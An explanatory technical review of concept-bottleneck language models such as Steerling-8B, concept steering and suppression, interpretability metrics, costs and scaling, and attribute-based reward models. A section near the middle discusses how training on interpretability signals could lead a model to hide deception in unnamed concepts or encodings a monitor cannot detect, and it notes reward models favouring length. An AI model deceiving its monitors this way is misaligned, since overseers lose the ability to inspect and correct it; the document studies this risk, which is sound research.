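h ← h + γ e_c

It repeats this in every layer from a chosen one onwards, with the strength γ adjusted for each concept.

Steering CB-LLM changes a unit just before the final layer, which adds a fixed amount to the logits of certain words. In Steerling-8B, the remaining layers also process the added vector, so the text can adapt to it. But the logit formula then doesn't predict the effect of steering, because it describes only the last step of the computation.

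Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed opening for 128 tokens. Mistral Small 3.1, which had also written the Atlas tags, then gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, 2/(1/concept + 1/quality), which is low if either is low. For prompting, the researchers put the concept's name and description before the opening.

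| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength, a failure that Madsen and colleagues link to rarer concepts. They attribute both problems to the model never having encountered an added concept vector during pretraining.

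The formula shows why steering can work even when the concept's score, k_c, stays near zero. If someone adds K_c to the hidden state, the vector can still reach the head through the residual and change the text, but the explanation won't list that concept.

Mid-training therefore included four short phases of steering practice. The program used about 400 million tokens with concept labels on each individual token, added a concept's vector at the tokens that had its label, and trained the model on two extra losses:

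respond loss = −average of log k_c

express loss = −average of log P(characteristic words of c)

The respond loss trains the layer to give concept c a high score when c's vector is present. The express loss raises the total probability of the words that are unusually common in texts about c. This loss is 1.6 when those words have a total probability of 0.2, and it falls to 0.2 when their total probability is 0.8.

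In a short trial, Madsen and colleagues ran the same mid-training recipe with and without these phases. The combined score was 1.189 with them and 1.088 without. Most of the gain was in quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept rating rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. The rest of mid-training accounted for most of the improvement in expressing concepts since pretraining.

The full mid-training run scored 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 for prompting. The comparison probably favors steering, because the prompting score comes from the weaker pretrained model. That model had also not been trained to follow instructions, so it was unlikely to respond to a prompt as well as a finished chatbot would. When the researchers calculated the harmonic mean for each text separately, the average was only 0.963, because some texts expressed the concept but read badly and others read well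 but missed the concept.

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, reports a larger test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts per concept. Steering raised the combined score from 0.029 to 0.997, while quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not compare steering with prompting, and it is easy to beat a model that has no reason to mention the concept.

### Suppressing a concept

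Guide Labs launched Clarity, a chatbot built on Steerling-8B, in June 2026. It acknowledged at launch that changing the prompt can often have the same effect as amplifying a concept, and it presents suppressing concepts as more valuable.

Suppression adds the concept's vector with a negative sign and also lowers the logits of the words it favours:

logit of y ← logit of y − s × max(0, W_y · e_c)

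Here, s is the strength. Without the max, subtracting the concept would raise the logits of all words with negative weights. For a concept about academic publishing, Madsen and colleagues found that this promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

In one of Guide Labs' examples, the chatbot describes a computer scientist as a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral, and the company concludes that people can be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring. But the example shows only that gendered words disappeared. Testing whether the chatbot treats applicants equally would require swapping their genders and comparing its decisions, as Matton and colleagues did.

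Guide Labs also tested control on harmful requests. Suppressing concepts and copying the concept scores of the sentence "I cannot help with that" together reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The company says this effect was larger than that of fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the base models differ. Copying a refusal's scores will also tend to produce a refusal whatever the question, so the result would be more informative alongside the share of harmless requests that the method refused.

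### What the interpretability measures count

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures through pretraining, mid-training and post-training, the final stage that taught the model to follow instructions.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Name-to-token alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
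| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that the layer has learned to detect concepts, because the loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any one chunk. If a chunk has eight labels, about as many as the annotator assigned, a layer that gave every concept the same chunk score of 8/33,732, whatever the text, would also have a loss of about 0.002.

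Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives better evidence of concept detection. It reports an AUROC of 96.2% on held-out text, where guessing would score 50%. With so many concepts, however, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean more than 300 wrong concepts per chunk.

Name-to-token alignment tests the output side of the layer. For a sample of concepts, Mistral rates how well the tokens with the highest weights fit the concept's name. A rating of 4 means that the tokens mostly fit, with a little noise, and 3 means that many are off-topic, so 3.77 is good but far from perfect. Training directly rewards this match only in the short steering phases. Shuffling the names among the concepts and rating them again would show how high the ratings are for mismatched names. The rating does not measure when a concept activates.

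Concept contribution is the measure closest to the company's main claim, that the model's predictions run through its concepts:

contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

This ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during pretraining and reached 0.876 after mid-training. But its numerator includes the unnamed concepts as well as the named ones. In the invented example above, the contribution for "vanished" is 5.8/7.0, or 0.83, while the named concepts alone account for 1.6/7.0, or 0.23.

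Guide Labs doesn't report how much the named concepts contribute on their own, so their share of the 0.876 could in principle be anything from nearly none to nearly all. The unnamed concepts may well account for much of it. Most of the named concepts are topics, which determine little about the next token, and in a smaller model, compressing the unnamed vectors alone lowered the contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80. Publishing the three terms of the formula separately would show the actual split.

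The absolute values can also exaggerate the concepts' role. If the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' contribution is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the residual alone would give the same logit. A more direct test is to remove the residual from the finished model. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That is good evidence that the residual matters little on those benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute compared with the unnamed ones.

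Some of the unnamed concepts are easy to interpret. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes units for British spelling, for "you" in six languages, for numbers written as words and for broken characters. A text generator needs features like these, but a list of topics would not include them. The labels come from inspecting the tokens most strongly associated with each vector after training, so they are post-hoc explanations inside a model with built-in concepts. On a measure computed from the vectors, the unnamed concepts were typically less coherent than the named ones, scoring 0.20 to 0.30 against 0.35 to 0.45. A language model that read the tokens rated both groups about equally crisp.

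The independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining and then rose sharply in the last third, peaking at about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules that changed over the same period. The average share of masked tokens was rising from 20% towards 80%, which left the model little context, and the model's own predictions were replacing teacher forcing. The named and unnamed concepts then began to encode the same information. Tests on smaller models had not shown the problem.

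In mid-training, the researchers returned to a uniform spread of masking levels and added a second independence term, between the residual and the named concepts. The loss fell to 1.546, but rose to 2.863 after post-training, above its pretraining peak. The report calls this change a decrease, but correctly concludes that the overlap grew. Madsen and colleagues suspect that concepts change more abruptly between a question and its answer than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text. For a user of the chatbot, a low contribution from a named concept is therefore weaker evidence that the idea played no part, because unnamed concepts may represent it.

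### Can training make a model only look readable?

A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objects to the whole approach. The post, which has the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, argues that the concept loss is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. For example, if a developer punishes a model whenever a monitor detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the monitor misses. The post warns that Steerling-8B could likewise look interpretable without its concepts affecting its decisions.

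Guide Labs replies that the concepts feed into the logits through a linear path, so editing them changes what the model does. This answers the criticism as literally stated because, unlike with a probe on an ordinary model, a named concept with a contribution of 2 does add 2 to the logit.

Knowing each named concept's exact contribution to a word's logit doesn't fully explain a prediction, because the unnamed concepts and the residual contribute to the same logit. If a named concept wrongly adds 2, these other parts can subtract 2, leaving the prediction as if the concept had never fired. The list of named concepts is then misleading about why the model chose the word.

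Whether training encourages this depends on the loss. The concept loss trains the model to detect labelled concepts in ordinary text and doesn't penalise it for using them, so it creates little pressure to hide information. In that respect, the comparison with a deception monitor is unfair. The independence loss is a closer match because it penalises the unnamed concepts for carrying detectable information about the named ones. The easiest way to reduce that loss may be to encode the information in a form that the linear measure can't detect. In pretraining, the independence loss adjusted only the small network and vectors behind the unnamed concepts, but the second term in mid-training also acts on the residual, and through it on the main network.

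Ismail and colleagues trained classifiers to detect concepts from different parts of the hidden state in earlier models. The classifiers did better with the concept layer's part than with the residual. This shows that the concept layer carries the information more clearly, but the residual may still contain it. As with CB-LLM's side channel, a nonlinear classifier trained on the finished model would be a better test for hidden copies of the concept information.

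Even without hidden duplicates, the explanation would cover only the end of the model's computation, because the concept layer reads the hidden state after all 32 layers of the network have processed the text. The concept layer can show that a reply draws on "Wildlife" but not how the model arrived at a particular claim about elephants. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable, but the Clarity announcement invites users to explore how the model reasons.

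Madsen and colleagues suggest that future post-training could reward a model for which concepts it uses to decide, as well as for what it says. This would make the objection much stronger, because a model penalised for using "deception" could learn to keep that concept's score low and deceive through the unnamed concepts, which is the failure that the LessWrong post describes.

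## What concept layers cost in labels, compute and accuracy

To train Steerling-8B, Guide Labs needed concept labels for about 11 billion chunks of text. Asking a language model separately about each of the 33,732 concepts in each chunk would have taken about 370 trillion calls, so the company trained a small annotator that scores every concept in one pass. Text classifiers have the same problem on a smaller scale, where the total resources required are easier to calculate.

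### What the labels cost

Labelling the encyclopedia entries in DBpedia one concept at a time takes 560,000 × 476, or 266,560,000, answers.

Sun and colleagues timed Llama 3 8B as it labelled 1,000 texts from each of their four datasets. The model took 3.4 hours on the film reviews, which have 208 concepts, and 8.8 hours on DBpedia, where it gave about 15 answers a second. At that speed, labelling all of DBpedia would take about 4,900 hours, or 204 days. Processing many prompts in parallel would probably be much faster, but the model would still have to give the same number of answers.

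Scoring all of DBpedia by similarity took only 1.7 hours. It needs 560,476 runs of the embedding model, one for each text and one for each concept, instead of 266 million answers from Llama 3 8B, which is a much larger model.

Training the concept layer itself added little time. On DBpedia, CB-LLM took 9.18 hours to train and an ordinary classifier took 9.20. The difference was larger on AG News, where CB-LLM took 2.0 hours and the classifier took 1.4.

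The dollar cost depends on the language model's price, which varies widely. The next table assumes $0.10 per million tokens read, 130 tokens for a text with its instructions, and 20 tokens for each question. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Questions per call | Calls for DBpedia | Tokens read per text | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266.6 million | 71,400 | $4,000 |
| 10 | 26.9 million | 15,760 | $880 |
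| 476 | 560,000 | 9,650 | $540 |

The cost is proportional to the price per token, so asking the questions separately would cost about $80,000 with a model that charges $2 per million tokens. The table also leaves out the cost of the answers, which is small if each is a single word. Text Bottleneck Models instead have GPT-4 quote the text and write out its reasoning before it answers. If that took 100 tokens per answer, and written tokens cost five times as much as tokens read, the $4,000 would become about $17,000.

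### Several questions in one call

Asking ten questions per call cuts the cost in the table by 78%, because the language model processes each text 48 times instead of 476. Putting all 476 questions in one call adds a much smaller saving, because at ten questions per call the questions already make up nearly all of the input.

The main risk is that the answers affect one another. A model that has just written that the food was bad may be more likely to write that the service was bad too, which would strengthen the halo effect. With a long list, the model may also skip a question, and a program that reads the answers in order would then assign the later answers to the wrong concepts.

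The closest measurement is the test with bird photographs, where GPT-4.1 was less accurate when given 25 pictures at once. That test grouped pictures rather than questions, so the loss from grouping questions could be smaller or larger. A designer can measure it by labelling a few hundred texts twice, once with a separate call for each question and once with the questions grouped in one call, and checking whether the scores for different concepts are more strongly correlated in the grouped version.

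Reusing the model's stored computation for the start of a prompt can also save money without grouping the questions. If the text comes first and the question last, the model processes the text only once for all 476 calls. That leaves about 9,650 new tokens per text, the same as in a single call that asks every question, and no answer can influence another. This works best for people who run the model themselves, because commercial services usually still charge a reduced rate for reused tokens and may not offer that rate for short texts.

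Guide Labs avoided the multiplication because it had Mistral write free-form tags, so the number of calls did not depend on how many concepts ended up in the final list.

### The concept layer's share of a model

In Steerling-8B, the concept layer accounts for about 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the same layer would make up about 89% of a model whose other parts have only 10 million parameters, and less than 1% of a frontier model. The number of parameters in the layer is approximately

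2dn + 2R(m + d)

Here d is the length of the hidden state, n the number of named concepts and m the number of unnamed ones. Each named concept needs d numbers to compute its score and another d for its vector. The unnamed concepts use compressed matrices, with a compressed size R of 256.

| Parameters in the rest of the model | Length of the hidden state | Parameters in the concept layer | Share of the total |
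|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 320 | 74 million | 89% |
| 401 million | 1,280 | 139 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 2,304 | 208 million | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 3,840 | 313 million | 5% |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 330 million | 4% |

The concept layer's share of the model's size falls as d grows, because doubling d roughly doubles the part of the layer that holds the named concepts but quadruples the rest of the model, even with the same number of network layers. The layer's share of the training computation is smaller still, at about 3% for Steerling-8B.

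The projection for frontier models assumes a fixed number of concepts, but Madsen and colleagues want to reach millions. With a million named concepts, the first term of the formula alone would be 8.2 billion parameters at Steerling-8B's size, about as many as the rest of the model has. If the number of concepts grew in proportion to d, that term would grow as fast as each network layer, and the concept layer's share of parameters would fall only as models gained more layers.

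Compressing the named concepts the same way as the unnamed ones would reduce the 8.2 billion to about 0.5 billion. But the named concepts together could then vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, which would make it harder to keep a million of them distinct.

### Whether the penalty grows with scale

A concept layer that adds little compute could still make a model worse at predicting text. Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models to find out whether any such loss in accuracy grows with scale. Two families generate text from left to right, one with a concept layer and one without. The other two are diffusion models, also with and without the layer.

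They gave each family four compute budgets, measured in arithmetic operations. Within a budget, they trained four to six model sizes and gave the smaller models more text, so that all of them used about the same compute. They fitted a curve to the resulting losses and took its lowest point as the best loss that the budget could buy. They then fitted a power law across the four budgets:

best loss = a × C^α

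Here C is compute and a is a constant. The exponent α is negative, and the loss falls faster when α is more negative. A second formula, which also accounts for model size and the amount of text, estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| Family | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Loss with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, ordinary | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
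| Left to right, concept layer | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, concept layer | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The losses of the two kinds of model are calculated differently, so they are comparable only within each kind. In both kinds, the loss fell faster with the concept layer than without it, so there is no sign of a growing penalty from the layer.

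Madsen and colleagues summarise this as a small constant gap between lines with the same slope. The fitted exponents don't quite match that description, because the intervals with and without concepts don't overlap. Taken literally, the exponents imply that the gap shrinks and large models with a concept layer would eventually beat ordinary ones.

The technical report gives a more likely explanation. The list has 33,732 concepts whatever the model's size, so the smallest models with a concept layer consist mostly of that layer. They perform unusually badly as a result, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. This probably also lowers the estimates of the loss with unlimited compute, which are very uncertain. Dropping the smallest models, or giving them shorter lists, would show how much of the difference in slope remains.

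The experiment also covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" stated in the report. The ordinary models used 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and the concept models used 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰, a 50-fold range overall. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the most used in the experiment.

The second formula predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well over that distance, giving 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72. This means the model assigned the correct tokens about 10% less probability than predicted. The simple power law was much further off, at about 2.25. This is good evidence that developers can plan such models from small experiments. It doesn't show how much the concept layer affected the loss at this size, because nobody measured the loss of a matching ordinary model.

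### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

Guide Labs bases its claim that interpretability improves with scale on the same runs. All four of its measures improved with compute in both kinds of model, although compute alone explained only 49% to 75% of the variation between models.

Treating model size and the amount of training text as separate factors explained more, 62% to 94%. Larger models detected concepts better and had less overlap between named and unnamed concepts, while more training text mainly improved the match between a concept's name and the words it favours. So no single way of dividing a budget between model size and training text is best for all four measures.

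The forecasts of Steerling-8B's concept measures were less consistent than the forecast of its loss. The fit on compute alone predicted an independence loss of 2.16, and the report presents the actual value of 1.55 as better than expected. But the fit that also accounts for size and text predicted 0.62, which makes the result much worse than expected. Compute alone also slightly overestimated the concepts' contribution, at 0.92 against an actual 0.88. Since that measure includes unnamed concepts, a rise with scale doesn't necessarily mean that the named ones contribute more.

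### Steerling-8B against ordinary models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives average scores in percent. The averages cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned versions, with four in common. The compute figures are approximate.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
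|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Average of the others | | 57.8 | 45.4 |

The base model scores about 6 points below the average of the others, which is why the company says it comes within roughly 10% of them. After instruction tuning, the gap is about 12 points, or 26%, and only Llama 2 scores lower.

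Madsen and colleagues also say that Steerling-8B is ahead of models with comparable compute. It is ahead of Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but its lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Without GSM8K, it would be 1 to 2 points behind both.

LLaDA is a closer comparison, because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and used about twice the compute. LLaDA scores 10 points higher on average. The two models score almost the same on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B does better on two other tests of reasoning and everyday knowledge. But LLaDA is far better at mathematics and at MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, where it scored 65.9% and Steerling-8B scored 46.4%.

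The seven benchmarks don't include programming, which was Steerling-8B's weakest subject. After mid-training, it solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises. Today's open models are also far stronger than any of the six in the table, so the comparison with older peers doesn't show whether Steerling-8B is a practical alternative to a current model.

### How much of the gap comes from the concepts

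Measuring the concept layer's effect directly would require training an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without it, on the same data and schedule. Madsen and colleagues report no such model, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from each of the concept layer, the diffusion design, the training data and the smaller amount of compute.

Some of the gap has other causes. Only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics and code. After the researchers trained the model on another 10 billion tokens from a mixture with plenty of mathematics, its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.1%.

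The masking schedule also hurt accuracy. The MMLU score began to fall halfway through pretraining, as the average share of hidden tokens passed 50%, and eventually dropped about a quarter from its peak. In a later trial with 10 billion tokens, MMLU was 28.0% with a schedule that kept masking heavy and 41.6% with one that sampled all masking levels evenly. The same problem could have occurred in an ordinary diffusion model.

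Some parts of the concept design seem to have almost no effect on accuracy. Steering practice during mid-training barely changed benchmark scores, with MMLU rising from 37.0% to 38.4% and GSM8K falling from 43.1% to 41.5%. In a smaller model, compressing the unnamed concepts' vectors had no visible effect on accuracy. These trials all compare one concept model with another, so they can't detect an accuracy loss that every version shares.

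### What a strict bottleneck costs a generator

Madsen and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one with a residual and one without. The version without a residual had a higher loss throughout training. It scored 31% on HellaSwag, compared with 36% for the other version. Guessing among the four possible endings would give 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's accuracy above chance. The version without a residual also did worse on MMLU, and the researchers didn't know how these differences would change at a larger scale.

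Part of the drop in accuracy may come from compressing the unnamed concepts, which limits them to 256 of this model's 2,304 dimensions. Without a residual, the named concepts have to supply everything in the other 2,048, including grammar and spelling, which a list of mostly topics doesn't describe. Repeating the test with uncompressed unnamed vectors would show whether the residual is necessary.

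This seems to contradict Guide Labs' finding that the finished Steerling-8B performs almost as well without its residual. But that model had a residual throughout training, and dropout trained it to work without part of that residual. The residual may therefore matter more during training than afterwards. If so, developers could phase it out during training instead of omitting it from the start.

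Even the version without a residual was not a strict bottleneck in the original sense, because it still had 101,196 unnamed concepts. A generator that used only named concepts would probably perform considerably worse.

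## Reward models that score named attributes

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further so that it writes answers people prefer. In the most common method, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model usually gives each answer a single score. Several research groups have tried to replace this with a sum of scores for named concepts, which they call attributes or objectives.

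### What a single score hides

A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer returns one number, r. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where an annotator has marked one answer as better. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a prediction of the annotator's choice:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Training raises the probability of the answers that annotators preferred.

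The labels show which answer won but not why, so any feature common among winning answers can raise the score. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a language model trained on its scores then writes longer answers than people want. A reward model can also learn annotators' habits, which a single score would not reveal. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries.

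### How one weight can reverse the winner

A decomposed reward model scores each attribute, then takes a weighted sum of the scores. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset for training such models. It has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. People rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how sophisticated the language is) and verbosity.

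One example in the annotators' guidelines asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments, yes or no. One answer is "No" and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." The table combines the guidelines' ratings with the weights the researchers used for their 70-billion-parameter reward model.

| Attribute | Weight | "No": rating | "No": contribution | Full sentence: rating | Full sentence: contribution |
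|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 2.60 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.80 |
| Reward | | | 7.60 | | 6.70 |

The short answer scores 0.9 higher than the full sentence. If the verbosity weight were +0.40 instead of −0.40, the full sentence would score 8.30 and lead by 0.7. Any verbosity weight above 0.05 puts the full sentence ahead. A reward model with a single score could have the same mild preference for length, but it would have no verbosity weight to inspect or correct.

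### Regression on people's ratings

Nvidia collected the ratings from about 1,000 annotators, engaged through a contractor. At least three people rated each answer, and the researchers excluded about half of the annotations, mostly to remove disagreement and unreliable work. The reward model turns the hidden state at an answer's last token into five numbers, and training minimises their squared distance from the ratings.

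The attribute ratings are absolute, so scores are comparable between prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a Bradley–Terry score of 4 on one prompt may indicate a worse answer than a 2 on another.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers, the reward models chose the better answer 92.0% of the time with a 340-billion-parameter base model and 88.8% with Llama 3 70B. When the researchers trained Llama 3 70B on three older datasets instead, it scored between 66% and 79%. They searched for the weights that worked best, apparently on RewardBench itself, so the results are inflated, though probably only slightly, since there are only five weights to fit.

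Separate attributes also make it possible to train a language model to write answers with requested ratings, which a single score does not allow. Wang, Dong and colleagues did this with a method called SteerLM, asking for the maximum on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 out of 4 on complexity and verbosity. Their best version scored 8.28 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 7.96 before this training and 8.16 for Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct. Its answers were slightly shorter on average than before, so the gain did not come from extra length.

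### Weights that depend on the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a user wants help with mathematics.

The paper's model, ArmoRM, starts from a finished Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B, which the researchers leave unchanged. A linear layer reads its hidden state and predicts 19 attributes, using ratings from eight datasets. A small second network reads only the prompt x and returns 19 weights g_i(x), none of them negative, that add up to 1. The reward for an answer y is

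R(x, y) = Σ_i g_i(x) × r′_i(x, y)

Here r′_i is an attribute score with a correction for length. The researchers had found that most of their attribute scores rose strongly with verbosity, so that even a reward with no weight on verbosity would have favoured long answers. They therefore subtract some of the verbosity score from each attribute:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity

Each λ_i is chosen so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The two may still be correlated on other kinds of prompts. The corrected "correctness" score is also correctness minus a multiple of verbosity, so its name is incomplete.

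ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from. Both figures include an extra category that lowers most scores. ArmoRM learned from additional ratings and ten preference datasets, so the gain does not show that splitting the score into attributes helps by itself.

Weights that change with the input can undermine an explanation, as they did in LICEM, the text classifier whose weights carried most of the information about its labels. ArmoRM is less exposed to this problem because its weights depend on the prompt but not on the answer. Two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, so the difference between their rewards is

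R(A) − R(B) = Σ_i g_i(x) × (r′_i(A) − r′_i(B))

and comes entirely from the attribute scores. For any one comparison, the explanation is as readable as the table above.

Users no longer have a fixed list of priorities to audit. The network might give safety a low weight for a harmful request that is worded innocently, and nothing in the model would show why. Averaging the weights over groups of prompts would help find such cases.

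ArmoRM's internal computation is also less regular than that of a reward model with a single score. *reward-lens* (2026) measured the layer at which each model's preference between two answers reaches half its final strength. In a single-score model, this happened consistently about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average, and the depth varied widely from pair to pair, which the paper attributes to the prompt-dependent weights.

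### Whether the attributes differ from overall quality

Splitting a reward into attribute scores adds little if all the scores mostly track how good an answer is. In HelpSteer2, human ratings of helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. The guidelines also describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so it nearly restates the outcome that the attributes are supposed to explain. The concept "overall restaurant quality" had the same flaw in Text Bottleneck Models.

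Separate weights on redundant concepts such as helpfulness and correctness mean little. The best weights were 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.80 for correctness in the reward model with 70 billion parameters, and 0.30 and 0.74 in the one with 340 billion. This difference does not show that helpfulness matters only half as much to the larger model's score.

Wang, Dong and colleagues give a reasonable explanation for the high correlation between correctness and helpfulness. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so how helpful an answer was depended largely on whether it was factually right. In their data, verbosity and complexity are almost unrelated to quality, and verbosity is the attribute developers most want to control.

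Most of ArmoRM's scores, by contrast, rose with verbosity. One possible reason is that people rated HelpSteer2, whereas GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, the reference dataset for ArmoRM's length correction. Language models may let length influence their ratings of other attributes.

Editing a single attribute of an answer would test attribute scores better than correlations do. RM-Bench, a benchmark described in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), contains answers with a deliberate error and answers restyled to look more polished. It is usually used to compute one accuracy figure for the whole reward. Scoring each attribute separately on the same answers would show whether the correctness score falls when an error is added and stays the same when only the style improves.

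### Choosing which concept labels to buy

Rating every answer on every attribute is expensive. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that selects the labels likely to be most informative. It uses ten concepts, including truthfulness, safety and readability, and like ArmoRM it computes their weights from the prompt. For each concept, it predicts an average score and a variance that measures its uncertainty.

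In each round, a program considers every combination of an answer pair and a concept, such as "Which of these two answers is more truthful?", and buys the 320 labels with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is the predicted probability that the label favours one of the answers, the averages run over several plausible versions of the model, and H is entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain negative or zero.)

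If two versions of the model both predict 50%, their average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 0 and a label would teach them little. If they predict 10% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. At least one version must be badly wrong, and the label will help show which.

Over five runs, concept accuracy rose faster with this rule than with random selection or two other rules. Accuracy in predicting which answer won was about the same for all four, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would not notice that some models had learned their concepts less well.

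In the experiment, GPT-4o supplied the concept labels for pairs from UltraFeedback, and the researchers calculated each pair's winner as a weighted sum of those labels. Because the concepts determined the winners by construction, the result does not show that ten concepts can explain what people prefer.

The savings may also shrink with newer models. The main results use text representations from Llama 2 7B. With Llama 3 8B, acquiring more labels improved concept accuracy little or not at all. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's pretraining data included UltraFeedback, though a stronger model might also represent such concepts more clearly without it.

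They criticize ArmoRM on similar grounds, because its base model had already been trained on the same preference data. They also object that its list of concepts repeats some of them, that its ratings are spread unevenly across the datasets, and that nobody had evaluated the individual concept scores.

### Rewards computed from sparse autoencoder features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) needs no attribute labels. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that HypotheSAEs uses to find features, on hidden states from the middle of Llama 3. They then discard the model's later layers and compute the reward from the autoencoder's features:

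reward = Σ_i z_i × w_i

With Llama 3 8B, the reward model has 65,536 features z_i, at most 192 of which are active for any answer. The weights w_i are learned from ordinary preference pairs. After training, GPT-4o names the features by reading passages that activate them.

The feature names are informative but imprecise. A feature named "Harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and its examples include instructions for deleting evidence of a hack. "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of its three examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Such lines are common in polite answers, so this feature may partly reward sounding like a polite assistant.

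To test whether they could control the reward model, the researchers multiplied the weight of the feature most strongly associated with safe answers by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else. Under the formula, an answer's reward cannot change if the feature is inactive, so the result mainly shows that the feature is active on the intended answers. Measuring accuracy before and after the edit would show whether it improved the ranking of answers.

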